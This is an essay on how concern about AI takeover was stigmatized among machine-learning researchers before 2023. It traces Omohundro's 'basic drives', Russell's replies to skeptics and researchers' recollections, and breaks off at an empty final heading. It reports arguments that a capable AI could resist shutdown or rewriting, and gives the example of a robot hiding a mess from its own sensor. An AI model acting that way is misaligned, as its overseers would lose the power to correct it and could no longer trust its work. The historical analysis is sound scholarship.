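# How AI risk was stigmatized among machine-learning researchers before 2023

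## The concern about advanced AI, and why AI winters made researchers wary of it

In this report, AI risk means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Before 2023, many researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, treated that possibility as science fiction or fear-mongering. Some of their colleagues who took it seriously have since said that they were mocked or kept quiet. If they are right, the subject carried a stigma, meaning that people risked ridicule or lost standing for voicing a view, whatever its merits. The strength of that stigma is harder to judge than these recollections suggest, because a researcher who said nothing may have disagreed or never thought about the matter.

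### The basic argument

The objective people give a machine is an imperfect statement of what they want. If the machine is weak, this is a nuisance, because its operators notice the bad behaviour, stop the machine and fix it. A very capable machine could model its operators as well as its task, and could work out that being shut down or rewritten would keep it from reaching its objective. It would then have a reason to prevent both. This is true for nearly any objective, and it does not require malice, consciousness or fear of death.

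Staying switched on is the standard example of an instrumental subgoal, which is something useful for almost any goal. A capable system may therefore pursue it even though nobody asked it to. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, made the general case in a 2008 paper on what he called "basic AI drives". In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quotes Omohundro's conclusion that "all advanced AI systems are likely to exhibit a number of basic drives".

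Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), rejected this. He argued that evolution built the urge to control resources and influence others into humans, and that "there is no reason to build these drives into our AI systems". He also argued that a robot would destroy everything in its way while fetching coffee only if engineers brilliant enough to build it were careless enough to leave out every obvious safeguard. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) replies in one sentence that LeCun is ignoring Omohundro's line of research. That answers the first argument, because if the drives follow from having goals at all, nobody needs to build them in. It doesn't settle whether ordinary engineering safeguards would hold against those drives, and LeCun's position on that question was a respectable technical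 opinion.

Both sides were arguing about machines that did not exist. The argument applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can, and more strongly to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans in most or all intellectual abilities. Anyone who thought such machines were impossible or centuries away had little reason to consider the argument further.

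### Warnings from the founders

The worry began inside the field. In 1951 Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

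Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, was less sure that people could rely on switching a machine off. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed to checkers programs that could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He warned that a machine that works faster than its operators can follow may do damage before they know they ought to stop it. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". This is nearly the whole of the modern argument about imperfect objectives, but Wiener did not give the other half of the case for concern, a reason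 for the machine itself to resist being switched off.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. A machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one, and so on. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first version of the argument to 1959. In his better-known 1965 paper, Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

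People associated the concern about advanced AI with science fiction, and some dismissed it, before any AI winter. Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. Wiener wrote that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques", though he meant the man in the street, who assumed that a machine could produce nothing that somebody had not put into it.

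### Two winters, one of them disputed

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse after researchers fail to deliver what they promised. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, said the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He also joked, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets" (American Heritage, 2001). By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

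Historians usually date the first AI winter to about 1974 to 1980. Machine translation had already lost its funding after an official American panel reported unfavourably on it in 1966. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing the field for Britain's Science Research Council, found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended support for AI at most of the country's universities. In the United States, Congress barred ARPA, the military research agency that funded most American AI, from funding work without a direct military use. The big laboratories lost the generous, loosely supervised contracts they had depended on.

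The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that this amounted to a winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, he reports that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. On his account, Lighthill's commissioners wanted grounds for cutting off one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh, and the American cuts fell on a handful of elite sites. But those sites trained the people who later gave keynotes and wrote memoirs. Haigh's correction makes the first winter a smaller event but doesn't change how researchers remembered it, and the winter explanation of stigma depends on that memory.

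Nobody disputes the second winter, which began in the late 1980s and lasted through the 1990s, or longer according to Haigh. Its cause was the failure of expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of hand-written rules taken from human specialists. The showpiece was XCON, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and government funding returned because of fear of a Japanese computing programme. But Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, that companies which had bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC itself employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. The market for the specialized computers that ran much AI software had collapsed in 1987, and at the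 end of that year DARPA (formerly ARPA) gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle.

Some researchers had anticipated the downturn. At the 1984 meeting of the American AI association, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case that he said some were already calling the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter then in the news. In his scenario, autonomous vehicles don't work, start-ups fail, funding for anything connected with AI disappears, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

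Companies and researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Firms that had sold expert systems in the 1980s sold much the same idea in the 1990s as "business logic", and neural-network researchers preferred to speak of machine learning. "People were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers," Alan Mackworth, then president of the same association, told the reporter Robert Boyd (2005), in *Winning car needs no driver*. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, that fallout from the winter had "stigmatized artificial intelligence" as a term. He adds that neural-network researchers had another reason to avoid it, since a different school of AI dominated the associations that used the name and they felt more at home elsewhere.

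The field survived but lost the standing to make big claims. Its material losses were uneven. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs most. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. From 1995 to 2010, no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. However, Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

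### From failed promises to distrust of warnings

One explanation for the stigma is that the AI winters damaged the field's reputation. Confident talk of human-level AI had embarrassed the field twice, or at least researchers remembered it that way, and careful researchers learned to avoid it. A warning about human-level AI presupposes that someone can build it, so to these researchers it sounded like the same discredited hype with a frightening ending instead of a happy one.

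There is decent evidence for the early steps. In 1991 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" and described a retreat into specialized subproblems. David McAllester, a senior AI researcher in Chicago, wrote on his blog that "most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". Alexander quotes the remark in arguing that AI risk should be taken seriously, but it covers any talk of success in AI, not just talk of risk. If McAllester was right, optimists about AGI met the same dismissal as the people who feared it, and part of the apparent stigma on AI risk was a stigma on AGI.

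In *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist in April 2023, machine-learning researcher David Krueger writes that after several cycles of hype, most AI researchers had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving, which had itself been one of the wild promises of 1984. When people outside the field raised the concern again, he says, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. Krueger, who had spent ten years in the field, attributes this reaction to cultural and historical causes. His article offers testimony and argument but no data, and it doesn't adequately distinguish contempt for the question from unfamiliarity with it.

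Some researchers may also have kept quiet about AI risk for fear of causing another winter. One objection that Yampolskiy catalogues, which he labels "Keep it Quiet", is that public talk of AI risk might frighten funders, invite regulation and bring on another winter. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, and LeCun both publicly raised the prospect of another winter. Yampolskiy also reports that after he and a co-author published a paper in 2016 on how someone might build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried about how such work could affect the field's development and funding. He does not say who they were or how many. Still, most accounts of the stigma are less specific about who was pressured and over which publication.

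### Testing the winter explanation

This explanation fits younger researchers less well, because they had no memory of an AI winter. Someone who began a doctorate in 2012 at the age of 23 was born in 1989, as the second winter set in, and entered a booming field. Supervisors and textbooks can pass on a habit of caution, and Haigh's point about who writes a discipline's memoirs suggests how. But a habit learned secondhand ought to weaken as money and success return, and we cannot tell from this explanation how fast.

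The pioneers of deep learning remembered a different downturn, the long neglect of neural networks. Neural networks had dropped out of mainstream AI by the 1970s, and the boom of the 1980s did not bring them back into its textbooks. One standard textbook of 1983 dismissed the approach in two sentences. Interest revived in the mid-1990s, but neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, who worked through those years and shared the Turing Award for 2018, had good reason to fear a change in fashion and to distrust a confident consensus about what AI could never do. By the end of 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning publicly about AI risk while LeCun was still dismissing it, so years of neglect do not seem to lead researchers reliably to either view.

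The AI winters probably deepened a dismissal that already existed. Good was puzzled by the silence in 1965, when the field was at its most confident, and two years later Minsky's line about pets treated a machine takeover as a joke. One joke is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers could be confident about AGI without taking its danger seriously, which the winters alone would not explain.

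Yampolskiy's survey lists other possible reasons for researchers' skepticism, including self-interest. He argues that people whose salaries, reputations and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and he compares them to the tobacco and oil industries. He adds that expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety, that many critics have not read the literature or have met only its weaker arguments, and that optimism and confirmation bias also contribute. He also suspects many researchers of "Terminator-aversion", a reflex they learned from press coverage.

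These explanations are plausible, but Yampolskiy did not measure any of them. He is also not neutral. He writes of "denialism", treats disagreement largely as a problem to fix through education, and admits that as a safety researcher he would benefit if his field grew. Self-interest is an awkward explanation in any case, because it can make researchers hide their worry or keep them from worrying at all, and there is concern to uncover only in the first case.

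### Three explanations for a researcher's silence

That difference affects how to interpret all the evidence from before 2023. A machine-learning researcher who said nothing about AI risk in 2016 may have been worried but expected to be penalized for admitting it, which would be stigma. The researcher may also have looked at the argument and sincerely thought it wrong, or too remote to matter, or may never have encountered the question.

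If concern about AI risk was stigmatized, people should have said different things in private or anonymously than they said in public, and some should have suffered for speaking up. Alexander quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, as writing that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. This suggests stigma, but it is hearsay from an advocate, and colleagues who agreed with Russell were the most likely to confide in him. People may also keep a half-formed opinion private simply out of caution.

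Researchers who sincerely disagree should give the same answer in an anonymous questionnaire as on a conference stage. They could state the argument fairly and say where it fails, as LeCun did over safeguards, and would not change their minds on hearing it again. They might still mock the concern, since people often ridicule views they think are silly. Their ridicule can silence others even when they are not hiding any concern of their own.

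A researcher who had never considered the question would give a vague or improvised answer, would not recognize the basic argument, and might change their view noticeably after a first serious conversation about it.

Stigma can also produce pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. Their silence then reinforces the mistake. Showing that this happened requires measuring both what researchers believed and what they thought their colleagues believed.

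The explanations are also compatible. If supervisors found AI risk too embarrassing to mention, their students may never have heard the argument. Those students would truthfully tell an interviewer that they had not thought about it and that nobody had discouraged them from doing so.

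## What AI researchers said in public from 2009 to 2019, and the replies

### A skeptical panel and a strange book

AI researchers formally considered loss of control before the argument became famous. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. The AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent skeptics about AI risk.

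The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, on the model of a 1975 meeting about the hazards of genetic engineering. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), described the members as leading AI researchers and reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion (Good's runaway improvement) and about large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Its members had worked on the question in subgroups before a three-day meeting, so unfamiliarity does not explain their skepticism.

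At least one member of the panel disagreed openly. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term control, told a computer scientist that computers would definitely out-think humans eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades. The computer scientist reported this without mockery in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009), but thought the New York Times report on the panel "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". Horvitz told the Times that "Technologists are replacing religion," a remark that Strudelkugel reposted on the technology site Slashdot in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*. But Horvitz also told American public radio that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some work on them.

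In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that people might be unable to control machines much smarter than themselves. The Economist's reviewer thought the prospect deserved "hard thinking", and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced concern about AI around the same time. Scott Alexander, who admired the book, called it "unabashedly a weird book" in *Book Review*, a post comparing it with Stuart Russell's later one. Dihal (2020) recalled in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* that Bostrom's passages on embryo selection had raised eyebrows.

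Journalists supplied some of the ridicule that followed. One wrote that you could "practically hear" Ng "facepalming" at Musk and Hawking, but that was the reporter's joke and is little evidence of what Ng said. Popular Science ran an article titled "Bill Gates Fears AI, but AI Researchers Know Better". Russell (2019) pointed out in *Human Compatible* that its writer had spoken to four researchers, all of whom had called the long-term safety of AI an important issue.

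One AI expert told the blog Marginal Revolution that superintelligence was no great risk because "smart computers won't create their own goals". Alexander objected in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that Bostrom's worry was that a machine would keep the goals people gave it. The expert probably hadn't read Bostrom's book. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning professor at Oregon State University, wrote in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) that the explosion metaphor made it sound as if researchers were piling up "a kind of Smartonium" that would go off once they had enough of it in one place. He thought this misdescribed the risks of AI, but he did not deny that AI had risks.

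### The 2015 open letter

On January 2, 2015, roughly 70 researchers gathered in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on AI safety hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The organizers admitted no reporters and promised that nobody would share anyone's remarks without permission. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", whose speakers included Bostrom, Musk and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz.

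The secrecy might suggest that researchers feared their colleagues, but they also had reason to fear the press. Dihal retells Russell's story of a World Economic Forum meeting held under similar rules. Russell guessed, "strictly off the record", that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Within two hours, the Daily Telegraph had published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminators. The secrecy in Puerto Rico did not last either, and by October the institute had put a group photograph online with the participants' names.

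The letter came out on January 11. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the full text and reports over 70 initial signatories. Among them were Dietterich, who was then president of the AAAI, Horvitz, Google's Peter Norvig and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The signatories called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter's strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, though a companion document on research priorities had a section on superintelligence.

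The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also lists Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Etzioni among its prominent signatories. The AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter under the same title in 2015, with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows. The signatures are good evidence that researchers could endorse AI safety research without embarrassment, but poor evidence that they worried about AI risk, because LeCun could agree with every sentence of the letter without changing his mind about anything.

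The headlines were more alarming. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* opened with Hawking and Musk, although its writer explained that the signatories did not want a ban. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for worse headlines and accused journalists of lying to their readers. Selman, who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that an AI takeover was a possible concern but "not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should work on superintelligence, perhaps first establishing whether the problem was real. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence. She said the letter was meant to show that AI researchers were responsible. A few days later Musk gave the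 institute $10 million for safety research, and the magazine's writer admitted underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence.

Selman sounds more relaxed in his magazine interview than in the slides he had shown colleagues in private. In those slides, in *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that members of the 2009 panel felt that warnings from outside AI were "too alarmist". Five years later, he reported, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machine perception was starting to work. The two accounts are compatible, since a researcher can think progress is speeding up and still doubt that machines will take over, so if stigma made any difference here, it was to his emphasis.

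### Ng, LeCun and Legg at NeurIPS

That December the leading machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, held a symposium on the field's effects on society. Conn (2015) reported in *The AI Wars*, written for the Future of Life Institute, that Ng and LeCun did not want to spend time on AGI, which they thought very distant. Both said another AI winter was possible, meaning that research would hit a wall and take years or decades to get past it. They were making a forecast about progress, not telling colleagues to keep quiet to protect their grants. LeCun had come closer to that in 2013, when he wrote that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades", but he was criticizing hype in general.

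Ng compared worry about human-level AI to worry about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied on the same panel that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". He argued that if a transition that large was coming, the responsible thing was to start on the technical, social and legal questions before anyone urgently needed answers.

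Ng said he was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to do it himself. LeCun told an interviewer around this time that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it", and he proposed ethics panels like those biologists had set up. He added that there was plenty of time, and cited Bengio, who was not yet worried either. Conn concluded that the panelists disagreed more about when to start safety work than about whether to do it, and nothing in Conn's account suggests that anyone laughed at Legg. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, May 2015) had likewise found less controversy than one might expect. Conn and Krakovna's institute wanted a consensus, so it was likely to find one, but the quotations mostly support them.

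### Russell's catalogue

In slides for a January 2017 conference, Russell (2017) listed "reasons not to pay attention" to AI risk, beginning with "It'll never happen". The list later filled a chapter of *Human Compatible* called "The Not-So-Great AI Debate". He wrote that reasonable objections might exist but that he had yet to see one.

Russell began with five "instantly regrettable remarks" and did not name the people who made them, saying only that all were well-known AI researchers. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell replied that arithmetic is not intelligence. Another was that nobody worries about black holes suddenly appearing near Earth, so there is no reason to worry about superintelligence. He replied that if most physicists were working to make such black holes, people would ask them whether it was safe.

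Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the chapter, that perhaps the most common response among AI researchers was "we can always just switch it off". He answered that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen this and taken steps to prevent it. People could no more switch it off than beat AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". His reply is sound for a machine already far cleverer than its operators, but it is a weaker answer to someone who expects engineers to catch the problem in less capable machines first.

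Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably beat humans at some short-term memory tasks. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive because humans let them.

The 2016 report of AI100, a long-term Stanford study of AI modelled on the 2009 panel, surprised Russell most. It said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument for the claim in the report, and recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. He read the report's sentence a bit strongly,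 since it included "probably" and may have referred to film robots, but the report gave no support even for the weaker claim.

Ng's best-known remark was that worrying about AI risk is "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Russell answered that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. This analogy assumes that people know the asteroid is coming, which is what Ng doubted about superintelligence. Russell's better reply was that companies and governments were already spending heavily to build more capable AI, so a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

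Several critics attributed concern about AI risk to ignorance or hostility to technology. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, compared it to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. David Kenny, a vice president at IBM, told the US Congress that people who did the real science saw no support for the "fear-mongering". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". Russell replied that this would make Turing, Wiener and Minsky Luddites. Others pointed to AI's benefits. Mark Zuckerberg said that "arguing against AI" meant arguing against safer cars. Russell thought this was backwards, because accidents destroy a technology's benefits, as Chernobyl had done for nuclear power.

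Russell answered LeCun's argument about built-in drives much as Omohundro had. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell replied that the machine might understand this and have no reason to care.

### Keeping quiet, and the charge of tribalism

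Some critics accepted that there were risks but argued against acting on them, a response Russell called deflection. They said that nobody can control research, or changed the subject to AI's benefits. In its extreme form, deflection meant recommending silence about the risks, which is the response in Russell's catalogue closest to stigma.

Russell's evidence for this is thin. The AI100 report had warned that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground and impede safety work. Russell thought Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, made a similar argument in a 2015 debate. Russell summed up the message as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding", but the wording is his, and asking people not to panic is different from asking them to say nothing. Atkinson also agreed, in a discussion with Russell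 that ITIF (2015) summarized, that work on safety precautions should already be happening.

Russell blamed tribalism, "the instinct to circle the wagons" against supposed attacks on AI. He thought the debate was splitting into camps for and against the technology, as had happened with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He said each side then refuses to concede any point that might help the other, and a member of the pro-technology camp who is too honest about a problem "is viewed as a traitor". That describes a social penalty for candour, but Russell names no AI researcher who suffered it. Tribal loyalty also doesn't imply that researchers were hiding their worries, since a loyal researcher may sincerely believe a bad argument because it protects the field.

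### What the catalogue is worth

Russell chose the examples, and he was looking for bad ones. Kelly, Zuckerberg and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom he also criticizes, were not AI researchers. The five worst remarks are anonymous, so nobody can check whether the speakers were joking or answering a question they had never heard. Russell says he had heard dozens of such arguments in articles and at conferences. That is too many to dismiss, but he doesn't say how many people gave him better arguments.

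I think the remarks about calculators and horses mostly reflect unfamiliarity with the subject. Capable people made arguments whose flaws they would have noticed with a minute's thought, which suggests they hadn't given the subject even that much. Contempt may explain why they hadn't, but we can't tell from the remarks collected here.

The critics also had a stronger case than the one Russell made look ridiculous. LeCun called the question "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Selman had a technical reason for doubting runaway improvement. He told Popular Science that computer scientists know "unlimited resources don't mean an exponential scaling up", because the difficulty of a problem can grow faster than the computing power available for it. He also complained that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", neglecting nearer problems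 such as software that breaches a mortgage applicant's privacy. Dihal, who studied stories about AI at Cambridge, reviewed Russell's book warmly but objected that "too many people are writing about the dangers of superintelligence" and too few about injustices that algorithms were already causing. Progress since then has counted heavily against the view that the problem was remote, but that view was reasonable at the time, and people who held it would have kept quiet even without a taboo.

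### Researchers who spoke up anyway

Alexander's 2015 list of researchers who took superintelligence or its risks seriously included eminent people writing under their own names. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, called Russell's concerns reasonable. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), said in Puerto Rico that future AIs "will not be under our control". Only one entry plainly mentions a social risk in holding such views. Andrew Davison, professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, at the risk of "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles".

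These were mostly established figures, so what junior researchers could publish is a better test of a taboo. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the worry about imperfect objectives into five research problems for ordinary machine learning. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its objective doesn't account for vases, or cover up a mess so that it no longer detects one. Two of the six, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, were graduate students when they attended the Puerto Rico meeting and signed the open letter. A general taboo on AI safety should have deterred them.

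"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Dario Amodei and his co-authors, deliberately set extreme scenarios aside, arguing that researchers could discuss accidents productively without them and that discussion of them tended to become speculative. The open letter had been similarly cautious. Neither document shows how colleagues would have treated a graduate student who wrote about extinction instead.

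## What researchers later recalled about speaking up

David Krueger began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, largely because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. He talked about extinction as a graduate student, and in 2026 he published a long account of how colleagues had reacted.

### A worried student in Montreal

Until late 2012, Krueger expected human-level AI to take about a century. An online course taught by Geoffrey Hinton cut his estimate to a couple of decades. Krueger wrote in 2023 that he had assumed researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. He went to Montreal expecting to find that his new colleagues had such reasons, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had never thought about the risk. Most had never thought about it.

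Krueger kept quiet at first, partly because he didn't know how people would react and partly because he was still learning to program. The first exchange he remembers was over drinks, when a labmate asked the table what would happen once superhuman AI arrived. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth" and that things would be hard to predict after that. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and they seemed surprised that he had a view at all. He admits he doesn't remember the conversation very well. The exchange is weak evidence of a taboo, because a labmate had raised the subject and such a blunt answer would get odd looks in most company.

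The arguments became serious after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Krueger says that the press coverage annoyed virtually all AI researchers, and that they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, attributed the concern to people reading too much science fiction. After the 2015 open letter, Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger, then sent the interview to the lab's mailing list with an article that Krueger remembers as critical of the letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread reached 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

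Krueger says the thread outed him for good as what people would now call a doomer. But his supervisor was willing to discuss the subject with a master's student, and wrote him 11 emails about it. Krueger also reproduces his first message, which dates from the time. He complained in it that the research priorities published with the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He also told the lab that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He had reason to exaggerate because he was trying to persuade skeptics, but he evidently thought the claim was plausible enough to make to them.

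He says that in those early years virtually everyone he talked to about the risk openly mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. He names hardly anyone except Bengio and quotes few of the insults, so readers have to rely on his memory for how common such reactions were.

He also recalls that deep-learning researchers dismissed Stuart Russell as "GOFAI", short for good old-fashioned AI, the approaches that came before machine learning. Russell's textbook and seniority therefore carried less weight with the people whose methods were winning. This was rivalry between schools of AI research, and Russell would probably have faced some of it whatever he was warning about. But it left deep-learning students who worried about AI risk without a senior figure whom their colleagues felt obliged to take seriously.

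### Polite lack of interest after 2016

Around 2016 the mockery mostly gave way to politeness. Krueger says *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first AI safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy. In the talk *AGI Safety*, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, also dates a shift to 2016, when theoretical problems became more concrete and leading developers began to set up safety teams. Bengio, who had called the concern nonsense, in Krueger's paraphrase, by then thought a few people should probably work on it.

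Krueger describes a typical conversation with a stranger at a conference. He would say that he worked on stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. The stranger would call that cool and mention their own field, such as computer vision. If Krueger asked whether they were worried too, they would say "not really". He felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult and changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs.

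These conversations are better evidence of indifference than of hidden concern. Krueger was sympathetic and asked directly in private, when a secretly worried researcher would have been most likely to admit it. Some may have been too wary of a stranger, and Krueger says he still doesn't know what was going on.

Scott Alexander attended the Future of Life Institute's second conference, held at Asilomar in January 2017. The next month, in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he reported that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker told of a postdoc who had studied the subject secretly so that his professor wouldn't find out, while the professor was secretly studying it too.

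If the story is true, it is a clear example of pluralistic ignorance. However, Alexander heard it from a speaker and reported no names, and anecdotes this neat tend to be embellished in retelling. The applause is better evidence, because it shows that a roomful of researchers thought the word "taboo" fit. The audience was friendly, though many attendees were publicly skeptical of superintelligence. Alexander joked that the sessions on unemployment gave them an excuse for coming. He also thought the conference had created common knowledge that everyone valued this research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

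### Ridicule of AGI itself

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who answered Andrew Ng at NeurIPS, recalled that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe" (Heaven, 2025, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, MIT Technology Review). When DeepMind started in 2010, its founders still met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that AGI used to be a dirty word, and Ng said he had thought the idea loony.

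Almost all of this was scorn for the belief that anyone would build AGI. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "AGI" with a 2007 book, belonged to the same fringe as Legg, although he was promoting AGI and did not expect it to be a catastrophe. Legg told TIME in 2023 that Hinton and Bengio had both thought him "pretty crazy", but they objected to his forecast, made publicly in 2011, of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

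Legg also used to tell job applicants how soon AGI might come and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted, because many people found "that sort of thing completely bonkers". He doesn't say whether the timeline or the risks seemed crazier to them. Krueger remembers a charge of fear-mongering, which nobody would make against an AGI optimist. That charge is the clearest sign in these recollections that worrying about AGI carried a stigma beyond that of believing in it.

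The stigma on AGI was fading by about 2020, when Legg said the idea was "coming in from the cold", though it still made some people uncomfortable. The word "superintelligence" seems to have stayed awkward for longer. Katja Grace, who runs the main surveys of AI researchers' opinions about the future of AI, told MIT Technology Review that she had thought people who wanted to be taken seriously in public should never mention it. She did not say that colleagues had punished anyone for using the word.

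### Why Bengio and Hinton say they set the concern aside

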